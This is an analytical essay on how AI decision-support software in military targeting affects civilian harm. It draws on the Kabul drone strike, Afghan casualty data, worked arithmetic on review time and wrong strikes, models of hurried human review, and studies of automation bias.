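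McKenzie's timeline helps explain both statements. Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. In the last 36 hours before the strike, American forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, with repeated mentions of a white Corolla. At 8:52 on the morning of the strike, one stopped at a compound they had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. They watched the compound with as many as six drones and followed the car from there for eight hours. At 4:51 in the afternoon it backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it at 4:53.

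The staff had watched the car for eight hours and the courtyard for two minutes, so they had a long record of the driver's movements but almost no information about who lived where he finally parked. McKenzie said they fired then because the car had stopped, which they thought would reduce the risk to civilians.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and eight hours of observation had not been enough to establish that. The formula used for the truck puts the chance of a wrong identification after eight hours far below one in a billion, but it assumes that each minute brings new evidence and that people interpret the evidence fairly. The official review found that the people watching Ahmadi had not interpreted it fairly.

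The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved, and found no violation of the law of war. His full report is classified, but a public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new facts as support for what one already believes. When Ahmadi took a computer bag from someone, the staff remembered that the airport attackers had used one, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from Said's briefing. They also mistook the containers he loaded into his car for explosives. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* says the containers held water for his home, where the supply was unreliable. Because the staff started with a wrong belief,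 each extra hour of watching gave them more apparent evidence for it.

Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher, described to PBS a 2010 strike in Afghanistan in which long observation also failed to correct a false lead. American forces knew roughly which direction the enemy was in. They picked out the nearest vehicles in that direction, followed them and then hit them from the air, killing dozens of civilians. A more realistic formula for the truck would therefore include some errors that watching cannot remove. If one nomination in twenty began with a false lead of this kind, accuracy could not exceed 95 percent.

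Time pressure still mattered in Kabul. Said told reporters that he had weeks to review material the staff had to absorb in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The staff were also tracking several other threats. Said's first recommendation was for procedures to counter confirmation bias. Software that took over routine work might have freed someone to argue that Ahmadi was harmless, but a headquarters has to assign someone that job, because people who share a belief can easily spend spare time collecting more support for it.

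Faster communication could have helped more directly. Teams supporting the strike could share what they knew only through a secure chat. Just Security cites press reports that CIA analysts in another location had seen signs of children, but their warning did not reach the operators in time. People may have died because of a delay of minutes in passing on information, a task software does well.

Lewis and Ilachinski, writing while the military was still investigating, asked whether AI could have prevented the strike. They suggested an alert for people entering the area, perhaps with an automatic pause before firing. Said later found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but he insisted that a viewer would have had to look very hard. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes Said's finding that a lack of high-resolution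 video contributed to the error. An alert might have saved the family, but poor video would make detection harder for software too.

Another of their suggestions, a program that compares a car's stops with a list of civilian sites, looks more promising. Ahmadi reached the aid organisation's office at 9:35 that morning, and the military staff apparently did not know what the building was. The program would have had more than seven hours to identify it. Lewis and Ilachinski note that the American military counts visits to suspected enemy places as evidence against a person but has no equivalent procedure for visits that suggest innocence. A search like Palantir's around the proposed target might still have missed the office, because Ahmadi had left it by the time the military fired. Someone would have had to run the search on every stop, with the office on the list.

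### Tactical patience and civilian harm in Afghanistan

In 2008, international forces in Afghanistan killed 828 civilians, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, even though commanders had already issued orders to protect them. Lewis and Ilachinski argue that such early efforts failed because commanders wrongly assumed that their forces were hitting real targets and killing nearby civilians as a side effect. CNA found that in about half the cases, soldiers had mistaken civilians for fighters and attacked them. Taking a second look at the target can prevent that kind of error, which a more precise weapon does nothing to address.

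Starting in 2009, the NATO-led force changed its orders for air strikes and checkpoints in response to CNA's analysis. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell where CNA could measure it, so a drop in the number of operations doesn't explain the whole decline. But tactical patience was one of many changes, and nobody has separated its effect from the rest. CNA was also evaluating the results of its own advice.

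Other counts show the same trend. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) puts the international forces' share of civilian deaths at 39 percent in 2008 and 9 percent in 2012. The share would also fall if insurgents killed more civilians, in which case these figures exaggerate the improvement. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* also found an overall decrease in the force's own casualty data for 2010 to 2013, though the pattern differed between air power and ground operations.

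The Afghan cases also show that waiting helps only if soldiers can use the time. One soldier at a checkpoint fired a warning flare at an approaching car, but the driver kept coming. The air was hazy, so the soldier decided he had time for a second flare, and the driver saw it and stopped. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots after a few of them hurt civilians, but CNA found that total harm went up because soldiers had lost one of their few ways of warning people. Some air strikes that began as urgent self-defence also continued after the danger had passed, without the more careful approval that an ordinary attack required.

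Waiting to strike can let a target escape or leave friendly troops under fire. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about a night in 2010 when he was escorting an Army convoy in an F-16. Fighters in a town attacked the convoy from four directions. He and his wingman could lawfully have bombed them but held off because they feared killing people in the surrounding houses. The enemy fire was doing little damage, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons arrived and destroyed the positions. If the fire had been more accurate, soldiers could have died during the wait. The Afghan casualty figures don't include enemies who escaped while being watched, so they can't show how often waiting did more harm than good.

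Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that killing civilians set back the military mission there. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) examined whether such deaths lead to more insurgent violence. PRI (2013) reported that the study covered 4,000 civilian casualties and 25,000 clashes in Afghanistan, and that an average of six additional clashes followed each incident of civilian harm. Heavy fighting can cause both civilian deaths and later attacks, so any study of this kind has to separate the effect of the deaths from the effect of the fighting. If the estimate is roughly right, a strike that saves ten minutes but kills a family can leave the force with more fighting to do.

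Joseph Felter, who co-wrote the study, said in a 2017 discussion at the Carnegie Council that civilian deaths during the 2003 advance on Baghdad would have been tragic but would not have stopped American forces from toppling the government. They became a military problem, he said, once the mission was to rebuild the country and win people's support. The Afghan evidence therefore supports patience less strongly in a conventional war, though the legal duty to take precautions applies there too.

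### Where the case for speed holds up

Speed helps most when it lets people act sooner on new information about civilians. The reported CIA warning in Kabul is a clear example, and so is a last-minute comparison of new images with the casualty estimate. These uses don't require anyone to spend less time looking. Automatic checks against no-strike lists and civilian records are also worth including, provided that staff treat an empty result as missing information.

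Saved time can be used to watch a target for longer only if the target stays within reach, a sensor is available, and a commander orders the wait. Commanders often have strong incentives to move on to another target instead. Even if they wait, more watching will not correct a decision that began with a false lead unless someone is looking for evidence against that lead.

The case is weakest for large wars, where the military value of speed is greatest. Deptula expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day in a war with China, and says he would not use the tools for limiting civilian harm against an invasion fleet or a deeply buried headquarters. That seems reasonable for a fleet at sea, but less convincing for roads, ports and power stations, which civilians also use. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues write in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale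 Combat Operations* (2024) that the Pentagon's 2022 plan calls for readiness to limit civilian harm in any operating environment. An anonymous American defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk, and that Chinese jamming could send weapons aimed at military targets into civilian ones.

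## Why saved time may be spent on more targets

When analysts need days or weeks to identify a target, their pace limits how many targets a force can attack. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* for the ICRC, argues that software that cuts this work to hours or minutes could let militaries "make more decisions", and so identify and attack many more targets. He cites a former Israeli official's claim that staff used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that software later produced 100 a day.

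Holland Michel expects most of the time saved to come from showing people less. A system might display only the vehicles whose movements fit a pattern the user cares about, or replace a stack of intelligence reports with one summary. Software can also combine steps that separate tools used to handle, so that nobody has to look at the result of one step before the next begins. People lose the chance to notice mistakes in any step they no longer look at, and at the extreme they see only one finished plan to approve or reject.

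The time estimates assume that checking a complicated system's output takes no longer than checking a simple one's. Holland Michel doubts that this will always be true, and he adds that the law and the rules of engagement may limit how much anyone can shorten the checks.

### What sets the limit once finding targets is fast

A strike needs a nomination, a review, an approval, and an aircraft or gun with ammunition. The slowest of these steps limits the number of strikes per day. Suppose an air headquarters can nominate 50 targets a day, review 100, approve 80 and fly missions against 60. It can strike 50. If new software lets it nominate 500, its aircraft still limit it to 60 strikes, so ten times as many nominations produce only 20 percent more strikes.

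The other 440 nominations still have an effect, because the staff could rank all 500 and attack the 60 that matter most, which would improve what they hit. If reviewers looked only at those 60, they would have more time for each than if they reviewed the 100 they can handle. Most of the outcome would then depend on the ranking, which would be done before any reviewer saw a file.

A long list of unstruck targets also gives commanders a reason to raise the next limit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will run out of ammunition quickly, and they propose a second decision-support system to speed up resupply. Hart (2025), a retired British air vice-marshal who works for the software company Oracle, wants NATO to be able to make hundreds of strikes a day against an enemy of similar strength. His proposals in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for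 Peer Conflict* include delegating the authority to approve strikes in advance, which would raise the limit on approvals.

When target nominations pile up, review time is the easiest thing to cut. The supply of aircraft and ammunition limits how many strikes a force can carry out, but a reviewer with twice as many files can spend half as long on each. This doesn't require buying anything or changing a rule, and the effects of less careful review may not show until a strike goes wrong.

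The law of war requires only feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets and assessing civilian harm cannot use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. On this view, a force that chose to work at that speed could not claim that a thirty-minute check is not feasible because a thousand files are waiting.

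### Why headquarters choose volume

A headquarters could use the software and keep the number of nominations where it was. Several pressures make that unlikely.

One reason is that militaries state their goals as counts and times. NATO Allied Command Transformation, the alliance's command for developing new methods of warfare, is working on a project called Next Generation Targeting, which is supposed to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a ranked list of 1,000 critical engagements and cut the time from information to decision by more than half. The command says that human judgement will remain the ultimate authority, but neither its public description of the project nor the US Army's goal of a thousand decisions an hour includes a limit on wrong targets. A staff can count the targets it processed by the end of a shift, but it may learn of a mistake months later or never, so an officer who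 reduces mistakes may have nothing to show for it.

Armed forces also want to use fewer staff. NATO says the new system can "shrink staff sizes and enable them to track and validate more targets". Both changes reduce the staff time available for each target. If a headquarters halves its staff and doubles its targets, that time falls to a quarter. The checks can stay as thorough as before only if the software does three-quarters of the work and leaves all the judgement to staff.

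The same tension appears at US European Command, which runs American operations in Europe. Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse (2025), in *Modernizing Military Decision-Making*, describe how their headquarters is moving its work onto the Maven Smart System. They think automating routine reports could save hundreds of staff hours a week, and they hope the freed staff will look for gaps in the information and for connections that others have missed. But they also expect staffs to shrink under current policy. Saving 400 hours a week frees the equivalent of ten full-time posts, and cutting ten posts would use up that time.

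Commanders may also come to expect answers sooner, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list as a risk. AI speeds up some parts of a decision much more than others, but leaders who see how quickly it gathers information may underestimate the time and people that judgement still needs. They may then cut both, leaving fewer people to do the work by hand if the software fails.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect cross-checking to suffer too. Officers have learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they hear, but too much information and too little time already make this difficult. In theory, a decision-support system makes it easier by putting all the sources in one place, but staff may assume that the software "already cross-checks everything" and stop doing it themselves. These are warnings about what could happen, not evidence of how often headquarters give in to the pressure.

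Faster striking can also create more work and more targets. Before a strike, the staff want another sensor on the target, and afterwards they want images of the damage. Those images show other vehicles and people, and detection software marks some of them, each of which must be checked. Survivors drive to a second site or make phone calls, which gives analysts further leads. The target list grows even if nobody intended it to, and the staff ask for more automation to keep up. This loop is plausible, but its strength in practice is unclear, and a shortage of drones or analysts would slow it down.

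Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* claims that the pattern so far has been more attacks with scant human evaluation. The group campaigns for stricter rules on weapons. A rising number of attacks is not enough to prove that evaluation was scant, because a force could strike more targets by hiring more reviewers. The claim also needs evidence of how long people spent on each target.

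### The arithmetic of review time and wrong strikes

Two formulas connect the number of nominations to the number of mistakes:

Review time per nomination = reviewers × hours worked ÷ nominations

Wrong strikes = nominations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift, for a total of 4,800 minutes a day. All the figures here are invented. Without software, they receive 100 nominations a day and can spend 48 minutes on each. Ten nominations are wrong and the reviewers catch eight, so the force makes two wrong strikes.

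The headquarters then introduces software that is more accurate than the old process, with only 5 percent of its nominations wrong. But it produces 1,000 nominations a day, which leaves reviewers 4.8 minutes for each. In that time they catch 70 percent of the wrong ones instead of 80 percent, so they stop 35 of the 50 wrong nominations and the force makes 15 wrong strikes a day.

The table adds two other ways of using the same software. It assumes that reviewers never reject a sound nomination and that the force strikes everything they approve.

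| | Nominations a day | Reviewers | Minutes each | Wrong nominations | Caught | Wrong strikes | Error rate among approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 100 | 10 | 48 | 10% | 80% | 2 | 2.2% |
| Software, same volume | 100 | 10 | 48 | 5% | 80% | 1 | 1.0% |
| Software, ten times the volume | 1,000 | 10 | 4.8 | 5% | 70% | 15 | 1.6% |
| Software, ten times the volume and the reviewers | 1,000 | 100 | 48 | 5% | 80% | 10 | 1.0% |

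Since the software arrived, the error rate among approved targets has fallen from 2.2 to 1.6 percent, but the number of wrong strikes has risen from two to 15 because the volume is ten times higher.

Even with 100 reviewers, enough to restore the 48 minutes, the force still makes ten wrong strikes a day, five times as many as without the software. Thorough review lowers the share of mistakes that get through, but each reviewer still misses one wrong nomination in five, and reviewers now receive many more wrong nominations.

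The example also assumes, generously, that reviewers who lose nine-tenths of their time catch only slightly fewer mistakes. If they caught 40 percent instead of 70, there would be 30 wrong strikes a day and the error rate would rise to 3.1 percent. In this example, the error rate stays below its old level only if reviewers catch at least 58 percent of the wrong nominations while spending under five minutes on each nomination. Experiments can test whether people can do that under time pressure.

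Two other assumptions may be too generous. The share of wrong nominations could rise with volume, because the first hundred probably have the best evidence behind them, while the thousandth may be based on a single blurred image or one phone call. Better software may also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. If it stops confusing tractors with tanks, reviewers will be left with mistakes such as nominating a former weapons store that is now a shelter but looks the same from above. They could then catch a smaller share of the mistakes, even with as much time as before.

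### More destruction without any mistakes

So far the extra harm has come from errors. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that harm could rise even if every target were lawful. Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, developed the argument with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

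The law of war permits some attacks but does not require anyone to attack a lawful target. Armed forces leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they can't get to them all. Shereshevsky compares a human staff that identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year with a system that generates fifty in a day. A force with such a system can come much closer to striking every target the law allows. He worries most about conflicts in which the two sides hate each other so much that moral and practical reasons no longer hold them back. In those wars, limited capacity may have been their main restraint.

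The earlier example can show how large this effect might be. Suppose that a strike on a correct target kills 0.2 civilians on average, and that a strike on a wrong target kills three.

| | Deaths from correct strikes | Deaths from wrong strikes | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software (90 correct, 2 wrong) | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Software, ten times the volume (950 correct, 15 wrong) | 190 | 45 | 235 |

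Of the 211 additional deaths, 172 come from strikes on correctly identified targets, so perfect identification would not have prevented them. Each of those strikes could also pass the proportionality test, because staff weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for one attack at a time. The test does not require them to total the expected harm from all the attacks in a day.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider, as one remedy, a stricter version of proportionality for strikes that rely on decision-support software. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. A threshold for each strike would do little in the example, where most correct strikes kill nobody and the total harm comes from the number of strikes. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce that number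 directly. But somebody would have to define "high-value", and Shereshevsky concedes that stricter limits could encourage defenders to hide more of their forces among civilians.

He describes the argument as theoretical and says that it needs testing. Two deeply hostile armies fighting in a city might cause about as much destruction without the software by striking as widely as their staffs could manage, perhaps picking larger areas instead of individual buildings. Researchers would need to compare similar campaigns with and without the software to find out how much destruction it adds, but few wars are similar enough.

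### Refusals and limits

Operators can make more decisions without carrying out more strikes, because some decisions are to hold fire. Holland Michel's report for the ICRC mentions that planning tools could let operators compare several courses of action in the few minutes when a target is within reach. Holding fire would be one of those options, and it could save lives if the operators would otherwise have fired on a first impression.

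In the example, though, the extra refusals protect hardly anyone. Reviewers reject eight nominations a day without the software and 35 a day with it, when there are ten times as many nominations, but most of those 35 people or places came under suspicion only because the software nominated them. A headquarters that counts them as civilians spared takes credit for correcting its own software. Publishing approvals and refusals separately, along with how many of each turned out to be mistaken, would be more informative.

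Commanders can also refuse part of the extra volume. If the headquarters in the example accepted only 200 nominations a day, its ten reviewers would have 24 minutes for each. Assuming they caught 70 to 80 percent of the mistaken nominations, the force would make 190 correct strikes a day, more than twice as many as before the software, and two or three wrong ones. A moderate limit would keep a large part of the military benefit and nearly all of the earlier protection against mistakes.

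Under such a limit, the commander would leave alone 760 lawful targets a day that the force could have struck, and some of them might be shelling friendly troops. The limit is much harder to defend when a brigade is calling for help than when the list consists of empty barracks. A limit that commanders lift whenever the fighting gets heavy would fail on the days with the most nominations.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, so they should redesign it and use the same technology to improve the checks. It calls on allied governments to agree on which judgements should remain human before the systems are fully integrated. Agreeing beforehand makes sense, because a headquarters that has already lost half its staff cannot easily go back to longer reviews.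 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think the net effect on civilians will largely depend on how military and political leaders ensure that the software is introduced well and that human oversight is sound.

### Whether more strikes serve the aim of the war

The best argument for volume is that it can shorten a war. Suppose an enemy will give up after losing 9,000 correctly identified targets. At 90 correct strikes a day, the force in the example needs 100 days and makes 200 wrong strikes. At 950 a day, it needs nine and a half days and makes about 142. The faster campaign has fewer wrong strikes in total because its error rate is lower, and correct strikes kill the same number of civilians in both. A shorter war would also save people who would have died in ground fighting or for lack of medical care.

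If the war lasts 100 days whatever the force does, the faster process leads to 1,500 wrong strikes instead of 200. The war would have to end within about 13 days for the faster process to lead to fewer than 200.

The argument therefore depends on whether the enemy has a fixed number of things whose loss would end the war. An invasion fleet comes close, because a navy cannot replace its landing ships in a month, so sinking them sooner ends the war sooner. But an insurgency can recruit, and in Afghanistan clashes increased after incidents in which civilians were harmed. Hart's case for hundreds of strikes a day concerns a war with a powerful state, in which any missile launcher left intact can fire later the same day. That is a good reason to have the capacity, but not necessarily to use all of it every day, even when the launchers are gone and only trucks remain on the target list.

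A well-made target list starts with the targets that matter most, so each further strike tends to achieve less. Suppose a commander wants to cut off an army's supplies, which cross a river on three bridges. Destroying the bridges may be enough. Software can then find 40 supply trucks stuck on the far bank, and the staff can strike all of them, but those supplies were not going to reach the army anyway. A daily report would count the trucks as 40 targets and the bridges as three. The risk to civilians does not fall in the same way, since striking a truck parked in a village endangers as many people whether it is the first strike or the fortieth. Under the proportionality rule, a smaller military advantage justifies less civilian harm, so staff should become stricter as they move down the list. With less than five minutes for each nominated target, they would struggle to judge how much advantage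 is left.

Quinn and colleagues think the American military has concentrated too much on the kill chain. Most of a senior commander's decisions concern where to send limited forces and when to change the plan. A strike depends on a handful of conditions, such as whether a suitable weapon is available and the lawyers have approved. Committing a reserve force or launching an amphibious landing can depend on hundreds, and a mistake affects the whole campaign. Staff could gain more by spending an hour saved in targeting on one of those decisions than on another strike or even a longer review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are optimistic about the software, write that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the headquarters also changes who decides, who validates and how people supervise the system.

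Low-value strikes also use up ammunition. A guided missile fired at the fortieth truck can't be used against a launcher that appears the following week, and factories may need months or years to replace it. Software that speeds up resupply can deliver missiles from the depots sooner, but doesn't increase the total stock.

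## How people review targets under time pressure

A reviewer with five minutes for a nomination instead of 48 will probably miss more mistakes. In the example of the headquarters that took on a thousand nominations a day, the error rate stayed below its old level only if the hurried reviewers still caught at least 58 percent of the wrong nominations. Whether people can do that depends on how much accuracy they lose when they hurry and how a machine's recommendation affects their judgement.

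### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often describe quick decisions with the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a reviewer is watching video of the truck and must decide whether a rocket launcher is under the tarpaulin. Each moment of video adds some evidence, and some of it is misleading, as when a shadow looks like a launch tube. The reviewer keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for a launcher raises the total, and evidence against one lowers it. The reviewer accepts the nomination if the total reaches an upper bound, *a*, and rejects it if the total reaches −*a*.

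The drift, *v*, is the average rate at which the total moves towards the right answer. A sharp image gives a higher drift than a blurred one. The noise, *s*, is how much the total jumps around on the way. The bound is how much evidence the reviewer demands before deciding. The model then gives:

Accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2*av*/*s*²))

Mean time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as *av*/*s*² grows. With a drift of 0.5, noise of 1 and a bound of 2, a reviewer is right 88 percent of the time and takes 3.05 arbitrary time units on average. If time pressure makes the reviewer lower the bound to 1, the average time falls to 0.92 units and accuracy falls to 73 percent.

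The hurried reviewer makes more than twice as many mistakes per nomination and reviews 3.3 times as many nominations per shift, so mistakes per shift rise more than sevenfold.

Extra time improves accuracy most when a review is short. Raising the bound from 1 to 2 takes about 2.1 more units of time and adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, while raising it from 2 to 3 takes another 2.4 units and adds only seven points. A headquarters may therefore lose little accuracy by halving a long review, but it can lose a lot if the review was already short.

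### A machine's suggestion as a head start

Now suppose that software has already put a yellow box around the truck and labelled it a rocket launcher. In the model, the suggestion can move the reviewer's starting point from zero to some value *z* closer to "accept". The reviewer then needs less evidence to accept the nomination and more to reject it. The chance of accepting becomes:

(1 − exp(−2*v*(*z* + *a*)/*s*²)) ÷ (1 − exp(−4*va*/*s*²))

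The drift is positive if the nomination is sound and negative if it is wrong. With the same drift and noise as before, a head start of 0.5 has these effects on wrong nominations:

| | Accepted without a suggestion | Accepted with a head start of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried reviewer (bound of 2) | 12% | 21% |
| Hurried reviewer (bound of 1) | 27% | 54% |

The suggestion raises the unhurried reviewer's error rate by nine percentage points and the hurried reviewer's by about 28. A hurried reviewer who sees the suggestion catches 46 percent of the wrong nominations, below the 58 percent that the headquarters needed.

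The size of this gap depends on the assumption that the suggestion gives both reviewers the same head start. If the unhurried reviewer, whose bound is twice as high, also got twice the head start, they would accept 36 percent of the wrong nominations. The suggestion would then do almost as much damage without time pressure.

A head start can still be sensible. The hurried reviewer accepts 90 percent of sound nominations with it and 73 percent without it. If 95 percent of the software's nominations are sound, the head start raises the reviewer's overall accuracy from 73 to 88 percent. But accepting every nomination without review would be right 95 percent of the time, so a reviewer who settles for 73 percent certainty has no reason to review them. Review improves on accepting everything only if the reviewer takes the time to reach more certainty than the software's record provides.

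The model was built for simple choices, such as whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, which people usually make within a second or two. Target reviewers have a third option, which is to wait or ask for another sensor. They can also phone someone who knows the building, and may learn more from the call than from another hour of video. Their evidence may also run out. If they have only one satellite image, they soon stop learning anything new by looking at it longer.

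Evidence can also mislead reviewers. In Kabul, the staff read each new fact about Zemari Ahmadi as a sign of guilt. If misleading evidence makes the drift −0.5, raising the bound from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 27 to 12 percent. The model helps show how time and advice can interact, but its percentages are not estimates for real target reviews.

### West Point cadets and the public

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. The opposite problem, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it deserves trust. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report the most relevant experiment on future officers in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a test, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, all 25 or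 younger with some university education, who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds without time pressure, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds, which is shorter than the 20 seconds that reviewers in Gaza reportedly spent on some targets. They gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received advice, half of which was wrong, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

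Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 percent. The advice was correct in about half of these rounds, so the rates when it was wrong were about twice as high. In a statistical model of the rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI.

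These rates are encouraging, but the study's design probably made it easier to resist bad advice. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. Someone using the Maven Smart System sees the yellow box first, so the suggestion can influence how they read the image. The measure also leaves out cases in which a person's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. In a real review, those errors could also lead to a wrong strike.

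The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, barely above chance. The statistical model adjusts for this, but we can't conclude that military training caused the difference, because the cadets also had more background in science and AI and took the test three years later than the public. They were also students doing the task on a screen, with no lives at stake.

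Kahn and colleagues report much higher rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The number of rounds analyzed makes this comparison doubtful. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and about 44 percent of rounds included AI advice, so cadets should have received advice in about 520 easier rounds. The analysis covers 516, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet whose first answer was correct and who kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, such cases would make up most of the 44.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

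Cadets in the study changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Members of the public responded about equally to tested and untested advisers. In the model's terms, the cadets gave the better-tested source a larger head start. An armed force would want that, provided the description of the testing is accurate.

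The public sample came from an earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn, published in 2024, of 9,000 adults in the United States and eight other countries, including urban residents of China and Russia. According to Kahn and colleagues, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. A short introductory course could therefore make some officers trust AI too much. But Horowitz and Kahn collected their data in 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly.

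Reviewers may catch a smaller share of software's mistakes as it improves, even if those mistakes are no harder to spot. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. People may stop checking a machine that is nearly always right.

These results don't isolate the effect of time pressure. The harder rounds in the West Point experiment hid more of the aircraft, and the article reports no separate effect for the 7-second limit. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give similar reviewers the same nominations with either a short or a long time limit, and with or without AI advice. They could then test whether AI suggestions do more harm when people hurry, as predicted in the table above. Neither this study nor the military's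 published planning experiments made that comparison.

### The Vincennes, the Patriot losses and a targeter's account

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

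The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version of this claim. The system's data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who expected an attack and suspected the aircraft was an Iranian fighter, told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. In the model's terms, the head start came from the crew's own expectations, and they had only minutes to correct it.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence crews twice shot down friendly aircraft after accepting the system's incorrect classification. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably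 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

Training crews to trust their machines more might have saved the airliner but not the Tornado. More time could have helped in both cases, since the airliner would have kept climbing and the Tornado would have turned. But the crews didn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if either aircraft had been a real threat. The Vincennes case also shows that distrusting a machine, which protects civilians when the machine has wrongly marked them as a target, endangers them when it has correctly marked them as harmless.

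An army artillery targeter told Katrina Manson about clicking "accept, accept, accept", and he sounds much like the Patriot crews. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson argues that the pace of the work is eroding people's ability to cross-check the software's output. This is one man's testimony, reported by a journalist, and it doesn't include how many decisions he made, how long he spent on each or how many were wrong.

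The targeter may have come to trust the software because it kept being right, in which case accepting nearly all its recommendations would have been correct nearly every time. But he had little idea why it had flagged each target, so he would have struggled to spot the ones that were wrong. The ICRC warns that a user in this position may be left to judge only whether to trust the system. Another ten minutes would have helped only if he could have used them to examine the evidence behind the recommendation.

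### When quick decisions are good ones

Experienced people often decide well with little time. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of one course of action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

The drift-diffusion model can represent this skill as a higher drift, because an expert gets more out of each second of evidence. If the drift doubles from 0.5 to 1, a reviewer with a bound of 1 is right in 88 percent of cases and needs 0.76 units of time. A reviewer with a drift of 0.5 needs four times as long to reach that accuracy. A review can therefore be fast without being careless, and a minimum review time would waste some of an expert's time on easy cases.

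Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who was much more sceptical of intuition, to establish when to trust experts' quick judgements. They agreed that the situation must contain regular cues and that people must have had the chance to learn them through practice and feedback. An analyst who has looked at thousands of tanks and found out which identifications were right may meet both conditions.

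Target reviewers often lack feedback on both approvals and rejections. They rarely learn, for example, whether a person they rejected as a target was a fighter. Software also makes different mistakes from people, so experience with a type of target doesn't automatically help a reviewer spot the software's errors. An analyst who knows how a tired colleague misreads a blurred image may not recognise the errors of a detector trained on images of deserts and now searching a snowy forest.

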